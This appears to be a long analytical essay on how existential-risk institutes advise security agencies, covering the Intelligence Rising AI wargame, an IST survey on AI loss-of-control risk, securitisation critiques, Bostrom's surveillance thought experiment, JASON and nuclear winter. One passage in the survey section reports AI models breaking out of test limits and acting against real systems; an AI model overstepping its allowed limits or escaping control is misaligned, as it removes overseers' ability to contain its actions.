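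Avin and his collaborators ran more than 30 test events for the game over two years, with between 3 and 70 participants, according to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020). The five-day session at FHI in 2019 produced the first structured version. A second session followed there in February 2020, and testing of an online version began that April. In 2022 a new charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over the game's development.

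In the 2019 version, two teams represent states and two represent multinational technology companies. Players take roles such as an elected leader, a leader's AI adviser or a chief executive. Each turn covers two years. A session usually has 4 to 12 players, lasts about four hours and covers 10 to 14 years of imagined history.

Each turn, every team picks up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its AI research effort. The research follows a "technology tree", a chart showing which discoveries a team needs before it can reach others. Teams also have a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. They commit to their choices without knowing the others', and the facilitator then works out all the results together.

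In a hypothetical turn, one state publicly proposes a treaty on AI testing while secretly trying to steal a company's latest model. The company, unaware of this, assigns all its researchers to making the model more capable, leaving none to protect it. The facilitator compares the state's cyber power with the company's and rules that the theft succeeds. In the next turn, the company must decide whether to ask its own government for help, and the other state must decide whether the treaty is still worth signing.

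The game often continues until someone develops what its designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes most important parts of life in practically irreversible ways. The game is partly a way of persuading people, since one of the designers' stated aims is to make this prospect and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in government and business and to students of AI governance. The designers also want to teach players about research on governing AI and to study how they think about it.

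### Who has played, and what the facilitators noticed

The main analysis in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. For the paper, a specialist in drawing out expert opinion questioned the three senior facilitators about recurring strategies, lessons for policymakers, and how running the games had changed their own views.

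The facilitators thought that races to build advanced AI were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often negotiated agreements, which then came under strain. Cyber-security mattered a great deal, national and corporate interests were hard to reconcile, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

CSER says that successive groups of AI doctoral students and leading AI laboratories have used the game. It is also intended for government teams, but an earlier version of the analysis by Gruetzemacher and Avin (2024) lists the clients for the 43 games by type and labels none as government. Some clients are listed as "Other", which may include public bodies, and officials could have joined games organised by others. Still, the list is much better evidence of use by students and companies than by intelligence or defence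 agencies.

### Why a game says little about real states

The designers had four teams compete along a technology tree that already contains powerful AI. These conditions resemble a race, so it is unsurprising that players raced. The same players might have behaved quite differently if the tree had ended with modest improvements, or if one team had started far ahead. Forty-three games under similar rules are therefore much weaker evidence than 43 separate historical episodes would be.

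The facilitators also decided what happened in the games. A facilitator who believes that AI companies are easy to hack will probably let more thefts succeed, and may later conclude from the games that cyber-security is critical. The analysis relies on the facilitators' own recollections, in some cases of games played up to four years earlier. An outside observer with a fixed list of events to count could have checked how often agreements broke down.

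Players have less to lose than the leaders they portray. A student playing a president in a four-hour game can threaten a blockade without having to consider the generals, voters and allies that a real president would. Real governments can also consult thousands of specialists and take far more than two actions in two years.

Avin writes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that no tool can reliably predict AI's future, but that the available ones can help people imagine more possibilities and discuss them in common terms. That is a reasonable use for the game, since armed forces have long used war games to train officers, and an official who has watched a treaty collapse in a game may ask better questions about a real treaty.

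Gruetzemacher and colleagues classify *Intelligence Rising* as a tabletop exercise designed mainly for teaching. One facilitator can run such an exercise, while the largest war games can take a year or more to plan and last more than a week. Busy officials can attend a shorter exercise more easily, but it allows much less detail about how their departments would act.

CSER has surveyed players before and after games. Those surveys could show whether players become more worried about AI, but the game is designed to make AI's risks feel plausible, so greater worry might only mean that the game is persuasive. To test whether playing changes decisions, a ministry could randomly assign half of a planning team to play and brief the other half on the same subject. Several months later, assessors who did not know who had played could compare the two halves' plans. Evidence about a single decision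 could come from a dated memo in which an official drops a plan soon after a game and explains that the game exposed a flaw in it.

### A survey of American security professionals

Games are a poor way to find out what officials believe, because players are acting a part. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed officials directly, with support from FLI, the non-profit that had campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports 111 completed surveys, received between 30 April and 15 July 2026.

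Most respondents (87%) had worked for the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals and former under secretaries. Among those with government experience, 47% had served in the Department of Defense, 36% in the State Department and 21% in the intelligence agencies. That 21% is only about 20 people, so the survey is a poor guide to the views of intelligence officers as a group.

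| Question | Usual answer | Range of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI match people in all fields? | Median of 2032 | 80% expected it by 2035 |
| When will AI far surpass people in all fields? | Median of 2038 | 20 respondents said never |
| How likely is AI to be operating outside human control within ten years? | Median of 33% | The middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | Most said less than 10% | 26% said 10% or more |
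| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most said less than 1% | Some gave higher figures |

Many respondents evidently thought that AI could escape human control without killing millions of people. "Operating outside human control" might mean a permanent takeover or a program briefly getting out of a test environment. On 21 July, six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed a security incident involving one of its models during testing, and reports followed that other models had broken out of their limits and acted against real systems. Someone answering in August could have said that a brief loss of control had already happened.

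Most respondents gave extinction a probability far below the one in ten that Ord gives for AI, though his estimate covers a longer period and more kinds of disaster. The survey does not show that security professionals share the institutes' highest estimates.

They were also divided over whether reliable warning signs would appear before AI reached human level, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Some rejected the question's premise. One wrote that artificial general intelligence and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy", and others suspected companies of using the terms to attract investment.

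When respondents ranked threats to the United States, 72% put deliberate misuse by adversaries, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber weapons, among their top three. Automated disinformation came next, at 51%. The gradual surrender of human decisions to AI, the option closest to a loss of control, was chosen by 39%. Their main worry was therefore closer to the subject of the 2017 Oxford workshop than to the loss of control described in *Superintelligence*.

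### Does a majority think the risk is too high?

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) gave most prominence to a comparison between the risk respondents expected and the risk they would accept. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), its press release for the survey, announced that "a majority of national security experts" put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to pursue global leadership in AI.

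The figure behind this was 61%, but only 56 respondents gave usable answers to both questions. Many of the others said they were too uncertain to set a limit. The 61% represents about 34 people, or 31% of everyone who completed the survey. Even if IST had chosen the 56 at random, the margin of error would have been about 13 percentage points.

Respondents picked ranges of probability, such as 1% to just under 5%, and IST counted anyone who chose the same range for the risk and for their limit as "at" their limit. That would include someone who thought the risk was 1% and would accept 4%. About 9 of the 34 respondents counted as "at or above" their limit had matching ranges. The other 25, or 45% of those who answered both questions, put the risk in a higher range than their limit.

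The answers still show considerable unease among people who had worked on the subject. Asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI, 35% said less than 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more. This disagreement is probably more useful to a policymaker than the headline figure.

### Recruitment and sponsorship

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. More than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55% named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise. Security officials who had never dealt with AI, such as an army logistics officer or a Russia analyst, would have been unlikely to take part.

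Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably over-represents people who see AI as an important issue and are interested in the risks IST works on. The foreword, by IST's chief executive and a retired air force general, is more optimistic, describing the sample size as "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction". But sample size cannot prevent this bias, because a thousand people recruited through the same contacts would probably lean the same way as the first hundred.

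FLI's support is another reason for caution. In October 2025 FLI issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. That month, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) announced the research that led to the survey, with "a catastrophic AI loss of control scenario" among its subjects. The sponsor's interests may therefore have affected which questions people were asked, even if nobody interfered with the results. IST says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and it published the limitations on which this criticism is based.

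Respondents forecast dates by giving the years by which they thought a development had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Those dates should never get earlier as the probability rises, but 17 people put them in an impossible order and another 2 reversed them completely. IST kept only the middle date from the 17. About a sixth of the sample therefore had trouble with the format, which is a reason not to read much into whether the median was 2032 or 2034.

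### A Canadian workshop, and where shared views come from

In 2025 a Canadian policy centre and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop on scenarios for AI. Such workshops produce different evidence from surveys because participants accept an imagined future and discuss what their government would need to do. An official can therefore plan carefully for an AI that nobody controls while thinking it very unlikely. The IST survey recorded individual estimates, but its respondents did not have to agree on a response.

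The Canadian event had a more direct route into government because a central government office helped to run it, whereas IST's respondents answered confidentially as individuals, and many had already left their posts. However, IST reported how many people chose each answer, while ideas from a group discussion may come mainly from its most senior or talkative members.

Neither was the work of a university existential-risk institute. Officials may have reached similar views from AI's progress, intelligence reports or colleagues. IST points out that its respondents' dates for human-level AI are close to those of professional forecasters, but many respondents follow AI closely and could have read those forecasts, in which case their answers partly repeat them.

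In the survey, 96% of respondents said that only people should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said that AI should not control nuclear command systems by itself. These answers are close to what Ord had wanted, but American policy already required human authorisation, and many respondents had worked under that policy. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. IST did not publish the survey results until September, so they cannot have prompted the vote.

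The institutes' influence is more visible in the questionnaire than in the answers. In describing the debates behind their questions, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, both previously at FHI, who argued that whether a technology favours attackers or defenders can change with how much each side invests in it. IST also took advice from the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament on existential risk. Two of the report's four authors were on the forecasting institute's staff.

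## Arguments over independence, secrecy and threat framing

Some of the strongest criticism of existential-risk research comes from people who have worked at FHI and CSER. They and other critics warn that calling a danger existential may encourage emergency powers and arms races, and that the field may be too small and like-minded to guide policy alone. They also worry that advisers who need access to intelligence and defence agencies may go easy on them, and that secrecy may stop outsiders from checking the advice.

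Two older cases help test these concerns. In the 1960s, university scientists advised the Pentagon against using nuclear weapons in Vietnam and helped design a sensor system that guided bombing. In the 1980s, the Pentagon paid for research on nuclear winter, then barely changed its nuclear policy. In both cases, the Pentagon found advice more useful when it suited its existing aims.

### How an issue becomes a security threat

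Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises. Governments ignore some issues, handle others through laws, budgets and public argument, and treat a few as matters of survival, exempt from the usual rules.

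An issue comes to be treated as a matter of survival when someone with authority declares that it threatens something people value, such as the state, and persuades an audience to accept both the threat and exceptional measures against it. The audience may be the public or a small group of officials. The size of the danger does not decide whether the audience agrees. Traffic kills many more people each year than terrorism, but governments responded to terrorism with mass surveillance and war after 2001.

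Critics who apply the theory to the institutes argue that agencies may gain powers that outlast the danger. Researchers say the survival of humanity is at stake, which is the largest claim of this kind they could make, and almost any measure seems reasonable if the alternative is extinction. They take this claim to agencies that have secret budgets and coercive powers and are used to thinking about enemies.

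In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER, call the habit of responding to danger with emergency powers the "Stomp Reflex". Their main example is the nuclear age, when fear of sudden war led the United States to build up unprecedented military secrecy and give the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. They also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This evidence is weaker because badly run governments may both rely on emergency powers and cope poorly with disasters.

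In *Existential security*, Hobson, who was also at CSER, and Corry (2023) distinguish threats from risks. A threat is close and has a direct cause, such as an army at the border, whereas a risk is a condition that might one day lead to harm. An agency allowed to treat risks as threats will always have a reason to act. Hobson and Corry also ask who would speak for "humanity", and fear that powerful states would pass off their own interests as everyone's.

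Defenders can answer that some dangers need more than ordinary politics. Some scholars want governments to treat climate change as a security threat because they think nothing else will mobilise enough money and effort. Most of the institutes' requests were also quite ordinary, such as longer risk assessments and an official to check departments' plans. A government that has prepared for a pandemic has less need to improvise emergency powers during one.

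So far the British and American record fits this answer better than the critics' fears. Biden's 2023 order on AI relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for mobilising industry. But the government used the act to obtain information from companies, not to take control of them, and the next president cancelled the order within 15 months. In Britain, the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute without acquiring emergency powers. However, the minister who renamed it said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which suggests that security language can narrow the harms a government attends to even without exceptional measures.

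### Talk of an AI race

Securitisation also raises concern about arms races. When one state takes precautions, its rivals cannot rule out that it is preparing to attack, so they take their own and everyone ends up less safe. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that describing AI as a race could have this effect. They distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race, in which developers might neglect safety and governments might come closer to conflict. They also looked for descriptions of AI that would encourage cooperation. The warning came from within the institutes, since Ó hÉigeartaigh had been CSER's founding executive director.

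Some defence specialists agreed. *Killer Apps* (2019), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, said that the arms-race story was a mistaken view of AI's risks and created new ones. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) found that talk of an AI arms race between the United States and China had nonetheless become increasingly prominent over the previous five years.

An adviser who gets officials to take AI seriously by convincing them that it could be immensely powerful may also prompt them to try to get it first. Bostrom recounts a precedent in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the danger of nuclear fission, and the American government responded by building a bomb. Many of the scientists had joined the project for fear that Germany would build one first, but they carried on after Germany's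 defeat. Szilard tried and failed to persuade the government to demonstrate the bomb over an unpopulated area. By then the scientists had little say in nuclear policy.

The CSET researchers behind the chip controls also started from the belief that AI would be a source of national power. However, the American and Chinese governments had military reasons to compete that did not depend on Oxford's work on extinction. By 2026 the Trump administration was citing the race with China to argue against people who worried about existential risk, so the institutes can hardly be the main cause of the race.

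### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Critics often cite Bostrom's 2019 paper as an example of where threat framing can lead. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it.

According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". This has three features:

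- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean a disaster, not necessarily an existential one, that is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

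Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to destroy a city and could not be deterred, which would mean more than 8,000 potential attackers in a world of eight billion people. The police would have to stop all of them beforehand, so he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the recordings and alert officers, who could send a drone or a police unit.

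Bostrom does not say that governments should build this system, and he told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He gives no verdict on whether mass surveillance would be good overall. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He warns that mass surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. It would also do little about two states that are each tempted to strike first, because they would need an enforceable agreement.

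But Bostrom does present the hypothesis as a reason to develop the capacity for surveillance, a reason that grows stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He also argues against waiting for a clear danger, because a reliable system would take years to build and a lethal discovery might spread within days. A state could build the system early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it might make oppression more likely, but says the added risk might be worth accepting.

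Readers on both sides have simplified this position. Cremer and Kemp overstate it when they call surveillance and preventive policing Bostrom's "preferred solution". A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an online post about the paper, replied that Bostrom thought mass surveillance necessary only if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions. That reading is too narrow, since his argument covers any easy means of mass destruction. Cremer and Kemp's objection to turning a thought experiment into policy advice is stronger, because the list of policy implications at the front of Bostrom's paper includes "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" and a busy official might stop reading there.

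Bostrom's practical suggestions are much milder. He recommends background checks for some laboratory staff, better systems for whistleblowers, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. He thanked Matheny, among others, for comments, and IARPA under Matheny had funded research on how to get laboratory staff to report unsafe colleagues. Ideas may therefore have passed from the agency to the institute as well as the other way. Neither Britain's strategies nor the American laws on catastrophic risk include anything like a freedom tag.

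### *Democratising Risk* and the charge of narrowness

Cremer and Kemp mainly object to who does the research and what they believe. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field since it began, and that it combines three beliefs. Transhumanism values the far better lives that technologically enhanced descendants might lead. Total utilitarianism holds that people should maximise total well-being, including by bringing more happy people into existence. Strong longtermism holds that the best choice, at least in some situations, is the one with the best expected effect on the distant future.

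Few people hold all three. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, less than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. This matters for policy because the definition of existential risk depends on values. Under Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, and so would extinction in a nuclear war. An expert who tells a ministry that something is an existential risk may therefore be giving it a moral view as well as a scientific finding.

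The field's main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors pay for much of the work. Cremer and Kemp cite research in which diverse groups solved problems more accurately than uniform groups whose members were individually better problem-solvers. They conclude that a small group of similar experts should not try to influence powerful decision-makers directly. They want the field to recruit more widely, study extinction separately from which futures are desirable, and put proposed policies to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

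As an example of the field's blind spots, they note that Ord and *Future Proof* recommended research on safe AI rather than measures to delay or stop AI development. They think this reflects a belief that nobody can halt an important technology, and they cite weather modification as a counterexample. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt its enemy's supplies, and a 1976 convention against such methods seems to have curbed further research.

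Others outside the institutes share that belief. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares manifestos from three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster progress; and the DAIR institute, which wants marginalised communities to help direct AI. All three framed AI's risks in deterministic terms. People concerned with existential risk have also become more willing to consider a halt. FLI, for example, called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025.

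Cremer announced the paper in an online post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, where several readers objected that the paper covered too much and often asserted points without arguing for them. One complained that it never explained how a democracy could represent future generations, who cannot vote. Specialists in any subject are also unrepresentative of the public. A health ministry consults virologists because they think about viruses more than most people do.

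Whether officials hear from anyone else matters more. CSER and Ord were among dozens of witnesses who gave evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on risk planning. In a private meeting with an intelligence agency, there may be nobody to disagree with them, so Cremer and Kemp's criticism applies most strongly to confidential advice. Their paper, *Democratising Risk*, did find a place within the field, as a chapter in a 2024 anthology of research on global risk.

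### Torres's objection to longtermism

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential-risk studies by SJ Beard and the philosopher Émile Torres, traces the field's first wave to an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview. According to Cremer and Kemp, Torres and the philosopher Peter Singer have both warned that this outlook could justify almost any action if someone believes it improves humanity's chance of surviving to spread beyond Earth.

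The worry comes from a simple calculation. Expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Matheny once gave a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. The reduction in extinction risk for which he hoped to be remembered, 0.00000001%, is one part in 10¹⁰. Multiplying the two gives:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁶

On this arithmetic alone, a reduction in risk far too small to detect would be worth a million lives, so a government could kill 100,000 people to achieve it and still claim a large net benefit. Matheny did not propose this, and Cremer and Kemp accept that most people who share these beliefs have no such intentions. Like Torres, they fear that someone with power might use the reasoning as an excuse.

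One answer is that nobody could know that an atrocity would lower the risk by one part in ten billion rather than raise it. A war or a crackdown could easily make catastrophe more likely, and the same enormous numbers would then be a reason against it. Another answer is that a person can care greatly about future generations and still believe that some acts are wrong whatever their benefits. Ord, for example, also appeals to virtue and to duties between generations.

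Governments also don't need longtermism to justify preventing extinction. A 1% chance of losing the eight billion people alive now amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is reason enough for a security agency to act. Most of the institutes' advice on pandemics and nuclear weapons would make sense to an official who considered only the next two generations.

Torres's criticism is stronger on priorities. Ord's estimate of existential risk is a hundred times higher for AI than for nuclear war, and a ministry that ranked dangers this way would give AI far more attention. Yet a nuclear war could kill billions of people and not count as an existential catastrophe, because enough survivors could remain to rebuild. Ord did not tell the Ministry of Defence to neglect nuclear weapons, but an official who used his ranking without his caveats might do so.

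### Access and candour

An agency decides which outsiders to invite, and it may not invite back an adviser who embarrasses it. Advisers can therefore learn to soften their criticism without being asked. The agencies are also a source of danger. Armed forces build nuclear weapons, and Cremer and Kemp name military-industrial complexes and powerful states among the main creators of catastrophic hazards. An adviser might help an agency deal with other people's dangerous technology while keeping quiet about the agency's own.

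There is no good direct evidence of such softening because so little of the advice is public. The closest evidence concerns donors. Cremer wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop the publication of *Democratising Risk*, largely because they feared offending funders such as Open Philanthropy. The published text was the 28th version and followed comments from more than 20 reviewers.

Funders reacted much more warmly than those scholars had expected. One grantmaker wrote that the criticisms would not count against Cremer, Kemp or their institutions. MacAskill offered to help pay for more critical work, and another commenter wrote that whoever had given the warnings "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". If these assurances were sincere, the fear of losing money had affected people even though their funding was not under threat. Researchers who value a ministry's invitations could likewise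 censor themselves even if the ministry would not punish them for criticism.

The institutes got most of their money from elsewhere, so they depended less on agencies than many defence advisers do and could still pay their staff if they lost a ministry's goodwill. Researchers who had seen drafts of the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy still warned publicly that its hurry might conflict with safety, although their private comments may have been blunter or milder than their published ones.

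### Information hazards

Information hazards, the dangers of spreading true information, are the best argument for keeping some advice private. Nobody can withdraw a recipe for a lethal virus once it is online, so a researcher who finds one has good reason to keep the details from the public.

Keeping such a secret is difficult. Bostrom imagines Szilard discovering an easy way to make a nuclear bomb and trying to persuade other physicists not to publish related work. Few of them would listen unless he explained why, and explaining would spread the idea. Bostrom regards censorship as a stopgap at best, because other scientists will eventually make the same discovery. The history of the atomic bomb supports this view. Spies helped the Soviet Union build one by 1949, but Bostrom reports that it would have needed only another year or two without them.

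Secrecy may also leave an adviser's mistakes uncorrected. If an adviser tells an agency that a technique is extremely dangerous but withholds the evidence, officials must either trust her or find another expert with permission to see it. Cremer and Kemp argue that American nuclear secrecy did little to stop nuclear weapons from spreading and weakened democratic control of the armed forces. In her post, Cremer asked effective altruists to stop "classifying everything as info hazards". Another commenter replied that some findings, such as workable designs for a biological weapon that could kill everyone, should obviously stay private.

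The arguments for secrecy and for openness can both be right, because usually only a small part of a piece of advice is hazardous. A researcher could publish her conclusion and most of her reasoning, give the dangerous details to a few independent reviewers, and set a date for reconsidering the secrecy. Disclosing an agency's name, the general subject of a meeting or the size of a fee would not help anyone make a weapon. Information hazards therefore cannot explain why the institutes disclose so little about their private advice.

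### JASON and the Vietnam War

JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the Pentagon since 1960. In the spring of 1966 the physicist Freeman Dyson, a member, heard a senior Pentagon official propose that American forces "toss in a nuke from time to time" in Vietnam. The Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today* reports that Dyson and three colleagues, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, were appalled and decided to study the idea themselves. Their report is dated March 1967, but Weinberg later concluded that they must have done the work in the summer of 1966.

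*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, by Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, evaluated the military consequences of using small nuclear weapons in the Vietnam War and considered what would happen if the other side replied in kind. It examined how the Soviet Union or China might supply guerrillas with the weapons, and how vulnerable American bases would be, including the harbour at Da Nang and the helicopter park at An Khe.

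*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* concluded that using the weapons would bring "no military advantage commensurate with its political cost", as quoted by Kucia in *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*. According to extracts in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, the report also judged that the political effects of using them first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

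The four men left morality out of the report. *Worst Idea Ever*, a press article reposted on a discussion forum, says they feared the Pentagon would dismiss them as "soft" if they raised it. The study is evidence against the strongest version of the concern about dependence, since scientists with close access chose an awkward question and answered it firmly. But it supports a weaker version, because they used only arguments they thought their audience would accept.

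The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but the report may have had little influence on that decision. The same article says that most talk of using them was not serious. Officials already had to consider the reaction of allies, the risk of war with China or the Soviet Union, and the habit of restraint that had developed since 1945. The report gave them further reasons for a decision they would probably have made anyway.

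JASON had a more visible effect with a different project that summer. Some of its members, working with a group of scientists in Massachusetts, proposed an electronic barrier to stop North Vietnam from moving soldiers and supplies south. Many of them doubted that bombing the North was working and hoped the barrier would replace it. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, took up the idea. American forces dropped sound and vibration sensors along the supply routes through Laos. Aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where staff used computers to choose targets for air strikes. The barrier added to the bombing instead of replacing it.

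Neither piece of JASON's advice required the Pentagon to stop anything it was already doing, since it could reject nuclear weapons without giving up anything it was using, and the sensors gave it a new capability. Once the sensor system existed, the scientists could not control what it was used for, just as Szilard could not control the use of the bomb. Researchers who design tests for dangerous AI could have the same problem, because an intelligence agency can use a test of how well models attack computer networks to choose which model to use.

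JASON's members had security clearances and worked on questions about a war in progress, often with secret information. Most had secure careers in physics and could risk losing the Pentagon's favour. Researchers at FHI and CSER, by contrast, usually worked from public sources and on shorter contracts, so they knew less about an agency's plans and may have had more to lose. But they published much more. The Nautilus Institute, a research group that studies nuclear weapons, waited 19 years for the Pentagon to answer its request for JASON's Vietnam report, which became public only in 2003. *Future Proof* was public from the start, so readers could compare it with British policy immediately.

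### Nuclear winter and the Pentagon

In 1983 a group of American scientists that included the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that a nuclear war could change the climate. Soot from burning cities would rise too high for rain to wash it out. It would block sunlight, the ground would cool and crops would fail. If the scientists were right, the largest attacks in the superpowers' war plans might starve neutral countries and the attacker itself, even if the first strike succeeded.

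The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency funded research on nuclear winter, including a review published by the National Research Council in 1985. Congress also required an official response, and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, delivered one that March, which Schiff cites in *Nuclear Winter Update*. Weinberger accepted that the climatic effects might be serious but stressed how uncertain they were. He argued that the findings strengthened the case for the administration's existing policy of deterring the Soviet Union, modernising American weapons, developing missile defences and negotiating arms reductions.

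He could reconcile almost any result with this policy, because the existing plans could stand if nuclear winter was unlikely, and deterrence mattered even more if it was likely. A finding that should have affected the choice of targets or the number of weapons became another argument for avoiding war in general. But published research can reach other audiences. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader that month, later said the warnings of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus for him to act.

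*Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, a newsletter's summary of a 2024 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a sharp fall in government attention and research money after the 1980s. Researchers at the laboratory, a defence contractor that works mainly for the armed forces, argued that the American security community was neglecting a catastrophic risk and that its deterrence calculations might leave out the worst consequences.

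In 2021 Congress authorised a new study of the environmental effects of nuclear war, according to Ross (2025) in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. The National Academies published the study, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in June 2025. The committee considered four scenarios, from a single detonation to large exchanges. For each, it traced what would burn, how much smoke the fires would produce, how high the smoke would rise, and how it would affect the climate, ecosystems and societies.

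The committee found major uncertainties at every stage, and these multiply. If each of five steps could be wrong by a factor of two, the final estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 32. It recommended that government agencies support projects in which several teams run their models on the same cases and compare the results. Ross says scientists are still divided about the effects.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear warheads, paid for the National Academies' study, but that does not show it influenced the findings. Congress set the study's terms and asked only about effects other than fallout, so the committee left fallout out, and the study does not give the full toll of a nuclear war. A sponsor can therefore limit what a report covers without changing its conclusions.

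The Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee also wanted researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes. This is sensible for an agency that has to plan for many kinds of attack. But existential-risk researchers mainly study the extreme cases, so they and the agency could read the same evidence and disagree about which results matter.

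Nuclear winter is better grounded than many of the institutes' concerns because researchers can check parts of their models against real events. Schiff cites satellite observations of a huge smoke plume that rose into the stratosphere from Canadian forest fires in 2017. No past event provides a similar check on estimates of extinction from AI, although researchers can test current AI models for dangerous abilities. If 40 years of physics have not settled how nuclear war would affect the climate, officials will always be able to cite uncertainty to delay acting on the institutes' warnings.

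But the institutes have an advantage over the nuclear winter researchers in that governments can act on many warnings about AI without giving up weapons of their own. Private companies build the most advanced systems. Britain spent £100 million to start testing those companies' models, while its defence ministry rejected a definition of autonomous weapons that might have led to limits on its own weapons. Advisers can expect an agency to be more receptive when the restrictions they propose would fall on someone else.
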